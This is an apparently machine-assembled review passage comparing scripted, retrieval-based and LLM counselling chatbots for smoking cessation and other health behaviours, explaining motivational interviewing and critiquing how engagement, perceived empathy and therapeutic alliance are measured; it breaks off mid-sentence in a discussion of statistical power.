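# Rule-based and LLM counselling agents compared: engagement, perceived empathy and therapeutic alliance

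## Scripted, retrieval-based and LLM counselling agents, and what motivational interviewing asks of them

A counselling chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, usually by text, about problems such as smoking, low mood or lack of exercise, using methods borrowed from human counselling. Its appeal is mostly practical, because trained counsellors are scarce and expensive, many people who could use one never look for help, and a program is available at any hour. ELIZA, which used fixed rules to turn a user's typed words back into questions, dates from the 1960s. Woebot and Wysa, two well-known later products, offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on unhelpful patterns of thought. They also began with scripts, according to *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2026). More recently, developers have turned to large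 language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and generate a reply word by word.

Researchers who test counselling agents often ask users how absorbing the conversation was (engagement), how far the agent seemed to understand them (perceived empathy), and whether they and the agent agreed on goals and tasks and formed some kind of bond (therapeutic alliance). An LLM can fit its replies to what the person has just written, which is a reason to expect it to score better on all three. Whether an experiment can show this depends on exactly what the experimenters compared, and understanding the comparison requires some knowledge of how the agents work.

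### One message, four kinds of agent

Suppose a smoker wants to tell a chatbot, "I smoke when I'm stressed, I don't know if I can stop." A good counsellor would notice both the reason for smoking and the doubt about quitting.

A rule-based, or scripted, agent follows a dialogue tree. Its designers write every line in advance and fix which line follows which answer. In the simplest version, the smoker cannot type the sentence and must choose among preset answers. The scripted coach in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026), a comparison of three physical-activity coaches, worked this way and had no language processing. Our smoker might see the question "When do you smoke most?", press a button marked "when I'm stressed", and receive "Smoking helps you cope with stress." A person wrote that line, and a clinician could have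 checked it. But there is no button for the doubt, so the smoker cannot express it. Trees also take a lot of work to build. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2025), Sun, de Wit and colleagues relied on a team of fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology to write theirs.

A retrieval-based agent lets the smoker type freely, interprets the message and selects the best-fitting reply from a set written by humans. Because the replies are written in advance, the risk lies in selecting the wrong one rather than in the wording. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built this way. A clinical psychology expert with experience in addiction reviewed its replies.

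Almusharraf, Rose and Selby (2020) show that choice unusually clearly in *Engaging Unmotivated Smokers to Move Toward Quitting*. Their software sorted each answer into one of 21 categories of reasons for or against smoking, each with its own stock replies. When a smoker wrote that cigarettes were relaxing during something stressful, it replied, "Let me see if I understand: smoking relieves you of stress". Our smoker would probably get the same reply, which is a decent one. But the software could assign only one category to each answer, so it would again ignore "I don't know if I can stop". It also failed to categorise some answers. In the last of eleven test groups, it recognised about three quarters of the reasons that smokers gave. Even a correct match could lead to an odd reply. After one participant listed "it smells bad" as a drawback, the program asked for a time when "it smells bad"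 had caused them to smoke. Only 3 of 121 participants expressed frustration, while 42 expressed enjoyment, though these figures come from voluntary comments.

The third agent is an LLM with a one-line instruction, such as "You are a counsellor who helps people stop smoking." No person writes or checks its reply before the smoker reads it. The reply will very likely address both halves of the smoker's message fluently. It may also open sympathetically and then give six unrequested tips on breathing exercises, nicotine patches and setting a quit date.

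Some evidence supports that worry. Iftikhar and colleagues took the clients' lines from 27 public CBT sessions led by humans, had a prompted LLM write new counsellor lines around them, and asked three licensed clinical psychologists to judge the results. The LLM kept closely to CBT technique but tended to lecture, impose solutions and leave the client little room. Its instructions were far more elaborate than one line, since experienced peer counsellors had refined them over 18 months. But the clients' lines were fixed beforehand, so no client could interrupt or object, which may have made the turn-taking look worse than it would be in a live session. Sun and colleagues raise the more basic concern that an LLM without guidance has no systematic way of following a therapeutic strategy and can produce an insensitive or harmful reply that no script would have contained.

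Hybrid agents are designed to keep the flexibility of an LLM while limiting its risks. Rules or scripts steer the conversation, and an LLM writes some or all of the wording. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes MIBot, a chatbot for smokers in which humans wrote five questions and a language model wrote a short response to each answer. The model's most common error was to reverse the smoker's meaning, so that someone who wanted to quit got a response implying that they wanted to keep smoking. The model, GPT-2 XL, was already small and dated when smokers used it in 2022, so this error is a poor guide to current systems.

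Aimi, the newer coach in the three-way comparison of physical-activity coaches, uses an LLM to write every word but splits the work among several prompts. One checks whether the conversation is ready for its next stage, and another checks whether the client has wandered off topic. A third draws up a plan from a list of counselling strategies that suit the stage, and a last one turns the plan into a reply. Its developers call Aimi LLM-based, but it counts here as a hybrid because fixed rules decide which prompt runs when. Each extra step can introduce errors. The developers' own example of an off-topic remark is a client who brings up job stress in a session about exercise. If someone carelessly reused that check for smoking, it could steer our smoker away from stress, which the smoker needs to talk about.

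### What motivational interviewing is

Many of these agents aim to practise motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are ambivalent about changing. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government treatment guide, quotes their description of ambivalence as a "common problem" that MI addresses. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons to change rather than supplying them, and avoids argument.

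Miller and Rollnick call the attitude behind this the spirit of MI. It consists of partnership, acceptance, compassion and empowerment; older accounts, which several chatbot studies follow, have evocation in place of empowerment. A conversation moves through four stages, which the current handbook calls tasks. Its contents page, in Guilford Press' *Motivational Interviewing*, attaches a plain question to each:

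- Engaging: "Can We Walk Together?"
- Focusing: "Where Are We Going?"
- Evoking: "Why Would You Go There?"
- Planning: "How Will You Get There?"

Within the stages, the counsellor uses several skills. Open questions need more than a yes or no answer. Affirmations name a strength or an effort. Summaries collect what the client has said so that both sides can check it. Reflections give the client's meaning back as a statement rather than a question. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases, while a complex one adds what University at Buffalo's *Motivational Interviewing Elements* (2025) calls a "deeper guess" about what the person means. The same teaching sheet advises the counsellor to ask permission before giving information, and then to ask what the client makes of it.

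All of this is meant to get the client to voice change talk, which means statements of desire, ability, reasons or need to change, and later of commitment and first steps. Sustain talk is the opposite, and favours leaving things as they are. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (2026) summarises current theory as holding that people become more likely to change as change talk grows and sustain talk shrinks. The same paper describes the effect of MI on substance use as small to moderate, and variable. That estimate comes largely from human counsellors, and researchers comparing two chatbots are usually trying to detect a small difference.

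Our smoker's message looks like sustain talk, because it gives stress as a reason to go on smoking, and "I don't know if I can stop" denies, or nearly denies, the ability to change. But people seldom wonder whether they can stop unless they have thought about stopping, and a skilled counsellor hears that and works with it.

### Following the method, ignoring it and contradicting it

A counsellor who adheres to MI might answer, "Cigarettes get you through the stressful parts of the day, and you've started to wonder whether you could manage without them. What would be different if you could?" The first sentence is a complex reflection because it adds a guess that the smoker has started to wonder, which the smoker never said and can correct if it is wrong. The open question then invites change talk.

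He, Basar and colleagues (2022), in *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, built an MI chatbot and a neutral one. The neutral chatbot used fillers or repeated the user's input instead of reflecting, listed reasons to quit instead of asking for them, and gave information without asking first. It might reply, for example, "OK, thanks. You smoke when you are stressed. Here are some common reasons to quit." Repeating a client's words is close to what MI calls a simple reflection, so the neutral chatbot was not entirely free of MI.

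A confrontational reply might be, "Stress is not a good reason to keep smoking. Every cigarette harms your heart and lungs, stressed or not. Choose a date this week and stop." Confrontational counselling developed in the treatment of alcoholism. Its practitioners give unrequested facts and advice and challenge beliefs that excuse the habit, though they need not be hostile. He and colleagues, who used it as the comparison in their 2024 experiment, cite studies that link it to greater patient involvement and more long-term abstinence, and others in which it provoked denial.

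Both of these replies are non-adherent, but the first leaves MI out and the second goes against it. Comparing MI with a neutral agent tests whether it adds anything to a polite questionnaire, while comparing it with a confrontational agent tests whether users prefer it to pressure. The gap would probably be larger in the confrontational comparison, but part of it may reflect dislike of pressure rather than any benefit of MI.

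### Why reflections are hard to script

Much of MI can be scripted fairly well. Asking open questions, asking permission and telling clients that the choice is theirs all require little knowledge of what the client has said. Affirmations can be generic. "You've really made a decision, that's great!", from the 2022 MI chatbot, suits anyone who reports an intention to quit. For summaries, Almusharraf and colleagues' program inserted the smoker's own phrases into a ready-made sentence and named the category they belonged to.

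Complex reflections are harder to script because they depend on what the client has just said and on what came before it. Script writers can prepare one in advance only where they can foresee the answer. In 2022, He and colleagues did this for smokers who light up within five minutes of waking ("You feel that cigarettes help you to start your day"), which works because the question has only a few possible answers. Free conversation has no such limit. Ten of the 21 categories that Almusharraf's team found can count either for or against smoking, which makes 31 kinds of reason. Writing one stock reflection for each is easy enough, but linking every possible pair, such as relief from stress and worry about money, would take 465 more, even before allowing for the smoker's history or mood.

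The little available evidence fits this picture. In the three-way coaching comparison, one MI expert coded the transcripts, and the median share of the scripted coach's reflections that were complex was 0% per session (interquartile range 0% to 50%). The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a single rater and 18 volunteers who were playing a role. Brown and colleagues also describe an earlier stress-management chatbot, tested with 30 graduate students, who liked its questions but were dissatisfied with its prewritten reflections.

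An LLM can produce a complex reflection for any message, but the reflection may be a poor one. For example, "You feel trapped, and you can't see yourself coping without cigarettes" goes beyond the smoker's words and sounds understanding, yet it strengthens the sustain talk. The main challenge in MI for scripted agents is therefore covering the range of things people say, while for LLMs it is judging which reflection to give.

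### Comparing styles and comparing technologies

Experiments in this field tend to vary either the counselling style or the technology, and it is easy to confuse the effects of the two. The two smoking experiments by He's group varied the style, using the same software, the same name (Roby) and largely the same questions in both arms. The Aimi study varied the technology, comparing an LLM coach with a scripted one when both were attempting MI.

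Neither the 2022 smoking experiment nor the coaching study shows whether MI is worth the effort in an LLM counsellor. Let R(technology, style) be the average rating that users give an agent. The smoking experiment estimates R(script, MI) − R(script, neutral), and the coaching study estimates R(LLM, MI) − R(script, MI). The designer of an LLM counsellor needs R(LLM, MI) − R(LLM, neutral), but neither study included a neutral LLM. The result from scripted agents would answer the question only if style mattered equally on both technologies, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. An LLM can supply the complex reflections that scripts lack, which should make its MI stronger. But LLMs also lean towards effusive sympathy, which Iftikhar and colleagues discuss as "deceptive empathy", so an LLM with no MI instructions may already seem warm and leave MI less to add.

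A technology comparison also does not show why users prefer one agent to another. In the coaching study, users typed freely to Aimi but answered the scripted coach by pressing buttons. If users rated Aimi higher, the reason could be better MI, more fluent prose or being able to type. A null result would be just as hard to interpret, because the speed of buttons might cancel out any advantage Aimi had in wording.

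Style comparisons have a similar weakness. If an MI script does no better than a neutral one, users may not care about MI, or the script may have delivered only a limited version of it. Brown and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that scripted reflections may have limited satisfaction and perceived empathy in earlier chatbots. This is reasonable, but an experiment in which every reflection is scripted cannot test it. Their own design doesn't isolate the effect of scripting either. The first MIBot version answered each smoker with "Thank you", while later versions generated reflections, so a language model and reflection, the central skill of MI, were introduced together. Each version was also tested on a separate group of smokers, without random assignment. Adding a version with scripted reflections and randomly assigning smokers to versions would have separated the effect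 of the language model from that of reflection.

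## How engagement, perceived empathy and alliance are measured

Most results in this field come from questionnaires that people fill in within minutes of a conversation. Researchers usually developed these questionnaires for other settings, such as online shopping, a visit to the doctor or months of psychotherapy. Chatbot researchers then dropped some items and reworded others. This is easier than writing a new questionnaire and allows comparison with older results, but it makes a rating of 3.4 for alliance with a chatbot hard to interpret.

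### Absorbing conversations and continued use

The User Engagement Scale comes from e-commerce. Its developers started with 124 candidate statements, cut them down using answers from 440 online shoppers, and checked the result on roughly 800 customers of a single company, which left 31 items. In *A practical approach to measuring user engagement*, O'Brien, Cairns and Hall (2018) reanalysed the data and proposed a 12-item short form, with three items each for focused attention (such as losing track of time), perceived usability, aesthetic appeal and reward (roughly, whether the experience was interesting and worthwhile).

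For their 2022 smoking experiment, He and colleagues left out the three items on appearance because they were interested in the conversation rather than the interface. They kept nine, such as "I felt interested in talking with Roby", and added a question about future use. Users answered from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Leaving out the appearance items is sensible when both chatbots look the same, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing questions can narrow the spread of scores and make real differences harder to detect, which matters when the expected difference is small. The three-way coaching comparison, *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, took different engagement items from earlier studies of conversational agents, so the two studies' engagement scores aren't interchangeable.

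Behavioural engagement is what people do with a tool, such as how many messages they send, how many days they open the app and whether they finish the programme. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of digital mental health tools, 22 of which reported on engagement. Some counted messages, while others reported dropout or the share of users who continued after a first assessment.

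Reported and behavioural engagement could differ. A smoker may find one conversation gripping and never open the app again, perhaps because it helped them quit. Another may send forty messages because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them. O'Brien and colleagues note that time on task can likewise reflect either absorption or frustration, and they describe the evidence linking their scale to behaviour as mixed. A higher score on the scale may therefore not mean that people use a chatbot more.

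An experiment's design can also make the behavioural measure nearly meaningless. In the 2022 smoking trial, the second session began about five minutes after the first, and the participants were students earning research credits. Only 5 of 165 dropped out at the second session. He and colleagues take this as a sign of potential for longer use, but most people would probably finish a conversation with almost any chatbot under those conditions.

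### Feeling understood

He and colleagues measured perceived empathy by asking users how much they agreed with three statements: that Roby seemed to know how they were feeling, seemed to understand them, and put itself in their shoes. The statements were adapted from a scale by the communication scholars Rebecca Rubin and Matthew Martin. People rate their own interpersonal skills on the original scale, whereas here users rated Roby. Three items are quick to answer, but one extra point on one item raises a person's average by a third of a point. The ratings also don't show why users agreed. Our smoker might feel understood because Roby made a perceptive guess, or simply because it repeated the word "stressed".

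Stewart Mercer and colleagues published the CARE (Consultation and Relational Empathy) measure in 2004 so that patients could rate their clinicians. It has ten questions, each worth up to five points. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Mahmood, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave it to 106 smokers who had talked to the LLM-based successor of MIBot. The chatbot did poorly on questions including whether it showed interest in the user "as a whole person" and whether it helped to make a plan of action.

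Mahmood and colleagues suggest that a lack of emotional intelligence or collaborative skill may explain this. The result on the planning question may have a simpler explanation. MI counsellors wait until the client is ready before they start planning, and the team had instructed its chatbot to do the same. The participants were mostly smokers with little confidence that they could quit, and the typical conversation took 19 minutes. A chatbot that followed MI faithfully could easily lose points on this question, even with users who felt thoroughly understood.

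CARE also cannot separate good clinicians from outstanding ones when both receive the maximum score of 50. In the study of nurses that Mahmood's team use as a human benchmark, the average score was 46, and 48% of the ratings were 50. This is less of a problem for chatbots, which so far score lower.

### Scoring an alliance questionnaire

In the 1970s, the psychologist Edward Bordin proposed dividing alliance, or working alliance, into goals, tasks and bond. Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg turned this into a 36-item questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, and in 2006 Robert Hatcher and Arthur Gillaspy cut it to 12 items, four for each component. This version is called the Working Alliance Inventory, Short Revised (WAI-SR). Each item is scored from 1 to 5, and researchers usually report averages.

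Therapists care about alliance because it is associated with better outcomes. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of nearly 300 psychotherapy studies that found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and treatment success. Alliance therefore statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.278 squared). Some of this association may be due to improvement strengthening alliance, since clients who are already getting better have reason to think well of their therapist.

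Researchers adapt the questionnaire mostly by replacing "therapist" with the chatbot's name. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) lists all 12 items as reworded for Woebot. Suppose our smoker answers a similar version after an intake interview and again after a second session about reasons to quit. The answers below are invented, and the statements are shortened.

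| Component | Statement | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | We set goals together | 2 | 3 |
| Goal | We are working towards goals we both accept | 3 | 4 |
| Goal | We agree on what I should work on | 3 | 4 |
| Goal | We understand which changes would be good for me | 4 | 4 |
| Task | I am clearer about how I might change | 2 | 4 |
| Task | I have new ways of looking at my problem | 3 | 4 |
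| Task | What we do will help me to change | 3 | 4 |
| Task | This is the right way to work on my problem | 3 | 3 |
| Bond | The chatbot likes me | 2 | 3 |
| Bond | We respect each other | 4 | 4 |
| Bond | The chatbot appreciates me | 3 | 2 |
| Bond | It cares about me even when it disapproves | 2 | 2 |

The goal average rises from 3.00 to 3.75 and the task average from 2.75 to 3.75. The bond average stays at 2.75 because a gain on one item cancels a loss on another. The smoker has found the second session more useful but feels no closer to the chatbot. The overall score rises from 2.83 to 3.42, so a paper that reported only this score could correctly say that alliance had grown, but many readers would take that to mean a warmer relationship.

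Similarly, in the 2022 smoking trial, alliance with both chatbots rose between sessions, but only on goal and task. He et al. suggest that the factual information and the discussion of pros and cons in the second session caused the rise. That seems plausible, since the first session was an intake interview and gave smokers little to agree with.

Our smoker's 3.42 is also just below 3.45, the threshold several chatbot papers use for a "high" score. Darcy and colleagues took this threshold from a tinnitus treatment trial and applied it to the bond subscale. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a recent study of the LLM-based mental health agent Clare, applies it to the WAI-SR more generally. The threshold is a convention and doesn't mark any particular change for the user.

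Answer options vary too. The original WAI-SR runs from "seldom" to "always", whereas He's participants chose between degrees of agreement, so comparing their averages with published scores for human therapy is risky. The coaching comparison used the Session Alliance Inventory, a six-item questionnaire based on the WAI-SR and designed for use after every session. In that study, its answers ran from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely"). A score of 4.25 on that scale is equivalent to 3.6 on a five-point scale.

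### Can a chatbot appreciate anyone?

Darcy and colleagues had answers to the reworded bond items from 36,070 Woebot users within five days of first use. The average was 3.73 for "I feel that Woebot appreciates me" and 4.20 for the item on whether Woebot and the user respected each other. The average bond score was 3.84, close to the 4.0 that earlier studies had found in individual CBT with humans and the 3.8 in group CBT. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports a bond score of 3.98 among 1,205 Wysa users with symptoms of anxiety or depression, also within five days.

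A client who says a therapist "appreciates me" is guessing at another person's attitude, and the guess can be wrong. Users who say this about a chatbot could mean several things. Some may think the program has attitudes. Others may mean that its messages are appreciative in tone, which is a fair description of text that someone wrote to sound that way. Others may be playing along with a likeable character, as people do when they talk about what a character in a novel feels. A literal-minded user who enjoys every conversation might choose 1 because software cannot appreciate anybody, and would then get the same score as someone who found the chatbot cold.

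Woebot's scripts tell users that it is a robot and not a person, so the Woebot figures suggest that most of those who answered did not take the item so literally. But the figures do not establish the "human-level bonds" in the paper's title. Only about a fifth of the 177,212 eligible users completed the questionnaires, and people who disliked Woebot had probably stopped using it or ignored the request. The human comparison scores came from other studies, after two to eight weeks of therapy. Woebot also asked the questions itself, inside the chat, which is a little like a therapist asking a client face to face, "Do you think I like you?" The authors worked for Woebot's developer, and they list this among their limitations, along with the lack of a direct comparison group.

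Users gave Woebot its highest ratings for bond and its lowest for task, where the item on being clearer about how they might change averaged only 2.53. These averages could mean either that users warm to a friendly character before the exercises have had time to help, or that the bond items are easy to agree with when a program is polite.

One statistical way to address this problem is to test for measurement invariance, which means checking whether the items relate to one another, and to what they are supposed to measure, in the same way in different groups. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* (2022) found that working alliance was conceptually the same in internet-based treatments with and without a clinician's support. This is encouraging, but the treatments without a clinician were not necessarily conversational agents. Invariance also concerns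 the pattern of answers, which could stay the same even if the items' meaning changed, for example if everyone read "appreciates me" as "is polite to me" when rating software.

The interviews behind another questionnaire provide more direct evidence. In *Assessing Therapeutic Alliance in the Context of mHealth Interventions*, researchers asked users of mental health services about their relationship with an app, and then went through the Agnew Relationship Measure, an established alliance questionnaire for face-to-face therapy. They kept 24 of its 28 items but reworded 16 of them, and dropped the other 4 because they found no suitable alternative. They also added an item about the app being like having a member of the care team "in my pocket".

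The problem is smaller when two chatbots are compared, since both groups are rating software, but it remains. An LLM may write "I really appreciate you telling me that" every few turns, while a scripted agent may never do so. If users then rate the LLM higher on "appreciates me", they may feel a stronger bond, or they may be accurately reporting what they read.

### Is there a digital therapeutic alliance?

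Researchers disagree about whether a user's bond with a counselling agent counts as a therapeutic alliance. Darcy and colleagues argue that their findings challenge the idea that bonds form only between people. Sceptics reply that an alliance requires two parties. One sceptic, cited by Malouin-Lachance and colleagues, argues that AI struggles to reproduce the emotional depth of therapy or its transference, the feelings from earlier relationships that a patient brings to the therapist.

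Malouin-Lachance and colleagues tried to define the digital alliance. They searched the literature up to December 2024, screened 1,091 articles and kept 28, of which 16 dealt with agreement on goals, 12 with the bond and only 8 with agreement on tasks. They propose a framework that includes all three, plus user engagement and the things that help or hinder it. They also note that no standard concept or measure exists.

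The title's question remains open, however. Only 12 of the 28 studies concerned AI-powered chatbots, and the counts show how many studies discussed a component, not whether users experienced it. Including engagement in the definition of alliance also prevents researchers from testing whether a stronger alliance leads people to use a chatbot more, because greater use would already count as part of alliance.

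Some of the dispute is over what "alliance" means. A scripted agent cannot agree to a goal as a person can, because its designers chose the goal before the user arrived, whereas an LLM can at least negotiate one in conversation. But the questionnaires record only the user's side, even in human therapy, and users do report some sense of alliance. It is more useful to ask whether their scores predict the same things as alliance with a therapist. There is some evidence that they can. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues describe work on unguided smartphone apps in which alliance scores predicted both use and reductions in distress. However, *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* cautions that the link with outcomes may depend on whether a clinician is involved.

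A four-week diary study by Xu and colleagues gives a better idea of what users mean. In random order, 26 university students used Woebot for two weeks and Wysa for two. Both apps relied mainly on predefined paths at the time (2022 to 2023), but Woebot led the conversation and mostly offered preset answers, while Wysa let users type freely and choose the topic. The students saved screenshots of moments that mattered to them and gave an interview every week. The researchers chose not to use an alliance questionnaire because they thought it might miss relationships that are new or that change from day to day.

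Eighteen students described a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the chatbots, and eight described none. One who felt a light bond with Woebot "actually kind of missed it" afterwards. In the paper's individual classifications, eight students bonded at least lightly with both apps, nine only with Woebot and one only with Wysa, though the summary totals printed for each app differ from this by one or two. More students therefore bonded with Woebot, even though Wysa allowed more free typing. Several students valued typing, and one complained that Woebot felt like "pressing buttons". But free text also gave Wysa more opportunities to misunderstand, and some students did not want to start a conversation when they were tired or had little to share.

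Students' bonds with the chatbots also changed over time. One student who ended with no bond to Wysa had earlier recorded a moment when typing to it felt like chatting with a friend. Another found Woebot comforting one day and more like a teacher the next. A student who had bonded with Wysa told it about a bad mood, hoping for comfort, and got a list of hotlines. A single questionnaire at the end of a session would reflect only the most recent of these moments.

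The students came from only two disciplines, received NZ$50 for finishing, and had all volunteered out of an interest in such chatbots. The interviewers also asked the students how they would describe "the relationship between you and this chatbot", and the wording implied that one existed. Still, eight students said there wasn't one, with phrases such as "just a tool", so the question did not force a positive reply.

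### Questionnaires written for digital tools

D'Alfonso, Lederman and colleagues (2020), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction*, argue that just replacing "therapist" with "app" is unsatisfactory because it misses anything specific to digital treatment, and they discuss two alternatives.

The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI) is shorter, with six items, two each for goals, tasks and bond, which users rate from 1 to 7. D'Alfonso and colleagues call its construction informal, and the items support that description. One of the task items, "This app is easy to use and operate", is about usability. The bond items are about whether the app encourages the user to complete tasks and helps the user to overcome challenges. This wording avoids the awkwardness of having users rate whether an app "appreciates me", but a non-conversational app, such as a good pedometer,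 could also score well on these items.

A later validation study with a meditation app found the D-WAI satisfactory overall. *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, a 2026 survey, reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the items are with one another and normally runs from 0 to 1. Alpha was 0.85 for the whole questionnaire but only 0.40 for the two task items, presumably because an app can be easy to operate without helping anyone. The total score is therefore usable, but separate scores for goal, task and bond are doubtful. Papers also disagree about the direction of the scale. According to Xu and colleagues, 1 means strong agreement and low scores indicate a strong alliance, while in the meditation survey 1 means strong disagreement.

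In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) gave a Dutch translation of the D-WAI to Belgians who had used AI chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support. Among 266 members of the general public, alliance scores correlated modestly with how often people used chatbots (rank correlation 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.38) but had essentially no relation to how long a typical conversation lasted (correlation 0.03). If this holds up, session length is a poor stand-in for alliance.

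In a second sample of 73 psychology students, however, alliance correlated with both frequency (0.36) and length (0.33). Over two thirds of these students rarely used chatbots for mental health, none did so daily, and only one typically talked for more than half an hour, so the larger sample is the better guide. The survey does not show whether a sense of alliance brings people back or develops because they come back. Bernaerts and colleagues also note that they did not formally validate the translation or tell participants which chatbot to think of. In addition, several D-WAI items refer to an app's tasks, but ChatGPT has no set programme of tasks.

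The other questionnaire, the mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM), is based on the interviews with service users. Its 25 items cover bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative, again on a seven-point scale. D'Alfonso and colleagues considered it the most carefully developed measure available in 2020. It was supposed to make rewording unnecessary, but it was designed for apps in general, and the study of Clare still had to replace "the app" with "Clare" throughout. That study used both the mARM and the WAI-SR, which is sensible while nobody knows which of them suits an LLM. Aimi's developers found no validated tool for rating conversations with LLMs.

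### Measuring the counselling itself

A trained rater judges whether a chatbot practised MI, because users' ratings cannot show this. The rater reads the transcript and applies the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), a scheme developed for sessions with human counsellors. The version in the coaching study has 19 codes for what the counsellor says, such as open question, complex reflection, confrontation and advice without permission, and 7 for what the client says. Client statements are also classed as leaning towards or away from change. The rater then scores the whole session from 1 to 7 for acceptance, empathy and MI spirit, and scores the client for self-exploration, starting each score at 4 and moving it up or down.

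Researchers calculate summary scores from the codes. In a session with 12 reflections and 10 questions, where the smoker makes 9 statements in favour of quitting (change talk) and 6 against, the ratio of reflections to questions is 1.2, and change talk makes up 60% of the statements that lean either way. Mahmood and colleagues treat a ratio between 1 and 2 as a sign of proficiency. These scores don't show whether the reflections were good, or whether the smoker's change talk came early and then stopped.

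Coding by hand is slow, so Mahmood and colleagues had an LLM do it, using a simplified set of categories. To check the results, two MI experts and two other team members coded ten of the transcripts, which contained 821 statements. Agreement across the raters was respectable for this kind of work, at 0.68 for the counsellor's statements and 0.67 for the client's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the automated version counts every question as consistent with MI, while the standard formula counts only open questions. The MISC was also made for speech, which makes text difficult to code for human raters and software alike. For example, "You smoke when you're stressed" is a reflection if the voice falls at the end and a question if it rises.

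The MISC empathy score is an expert's judgement of how well the counsellor understood the client's perspective, so it can differ from the empathy the client perceives. An expert may admire a series of complex reflections that the client finds tiresome, and some of Aimi's users complained about such reflections.

Clients can also rate the counselling style, using the Client Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing. He and colleagues based eight items on it, including whether Roby "argued with you to change your behavior" and whether it made the user feel confident of changing. They used these items as a manipulation check, to see whether smokers noticed the difference between the MI chatbot and the neutral one. Smokers rated the MI chatbot only slightly higher, at an average of 3.72 out of 5 compared with 3.50. A polite chatbot that never argues will score fairly well on such items even if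 it uses no MI techniques. The scripts may therefore have differed much more than users noticed, and an expert coding the same transcripts with the MISC might have found a wide gap.

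## Scripted smoking-cessation chatbots: motivational interviewing against neutral and confrontational styles

The two Roby experiments by He's group tested whether motivational interviewing (MI) improves people's experience of a chatbot scripted entirely by people. In the first, users rated an MI chatbot and a neutral one almost identically. In the second, users clearly preferred an MI chatbot to a confrontational one. The figures fit better with the second MI chatbot having been compared with a less likeable alternative than with the team having become better at delivering MI, although the software did improve between the experiments.

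### Roby with and without MI

He and colleagues ran the first experiment in spring 2021 with smokers from the student participant pools of two schools at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They recruited 182 people and excluded 29 who did not smoke or whose conversations were missing, incomplete or nonsensical. The remaining 153 had been randomly assigned to talk to either an MI version of Roby (78 people) or a neutral version (75 people).

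In the first session, Roby asked about smoking habits, nicotine dependence and any intention to quit. In the second, about five minutes later, it told smokers what percentage of their age group smoked and went through possible reasons to stop. Participants filled in the questionnaires after each session. Both versions asked the same questions in the same order but handled the answers differently.

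| Moment in the conversation | MI Roby | Neutral Roby |
|---|---|---|
| The smoker lights up within five minutes of waking | "You feel that cigarettes help you to start your day" | "you smoke within 5 min after waking up" |
| Reasons to quit | "What, according to you, would be some good things about not smoking?" | Lists common reasons |
| Figures on how many people smoke | Asks permission first | Gives them straight away |

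In practice, the contrast was narrower than these lines suggest. If a smoker could not think of a reason to quit, MI Roby also presented a list and asked which items applied. Some of its reflections were clumsy, such as "you have concerns about the consequences of smoking in that situation. That's great." He and colleagues cite a finding that simple reflections work as well as complex ones. If this is also true of chatbots, neutral Roby's repetition of answers overlaps with MI more than it seems to.

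After the second session, MI Roby scored 3.43 out of 5 for engagement, 3.35 for alliance and 3.46 for empathy. Neutral Roby scored 3.37, 3.30 and 3.35. None of these differences was close to statistically significant. He et al. had also predicted that all three ratings would rise between sessions for MI Roby only. Engagement and empathy did not rise significantly with either version. Alliance rose with both, from 3.25 to 3.33 on average, except on the bond items.

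Average motivation to quit also rose, from 6.08 before the conversations to 6.72 afterwards, on a ladder from 0 (no thoughts of quitting) to 10 (taking action to quit). The two groups gained about equally. He and colleagues infer that just talking to a chatbot about quitting can influence how people think about it. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the rise could also have come from answering the same question twice. He and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

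The gap in the manipulation check (3.72 against 3.50) was small, with a standardised difference (d) of 0.38. He and colleagues treated the manipulation as successful because the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but that shows only that smokers noticed some difference. He and colleagues concede that the difference may have been too subtle to affect anything else, even though they had moved the neutral script some way towards confrontation.

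Users' ratings of engagement, alliance and empathy were more closely related to their general impression of Roby than to its style. After the second session, they rated its competence as a communicator at 4.16 out of 5, although the transcripts showed that it sometimes misunderstood them. These competence ratings correlated with engagement (0.63), alliance (0.57) and empathy (0.52). The correlations do not show that a more competent chatbot would earn a stronger alliance, because a user in a generous mood may give high marks for everything, but they suggest that much of the variation in these scores has little to do with counselling technique.

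### What a null result from 153 smokers can rule out

Before recruiting anyone, He and colleagues calculated that 150 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.2. Cohen's f is the spread of the group means divided by the spread of individuals within the groups. With two equal groups, each mean lies half the gap away from the overall average, so f is half of d:

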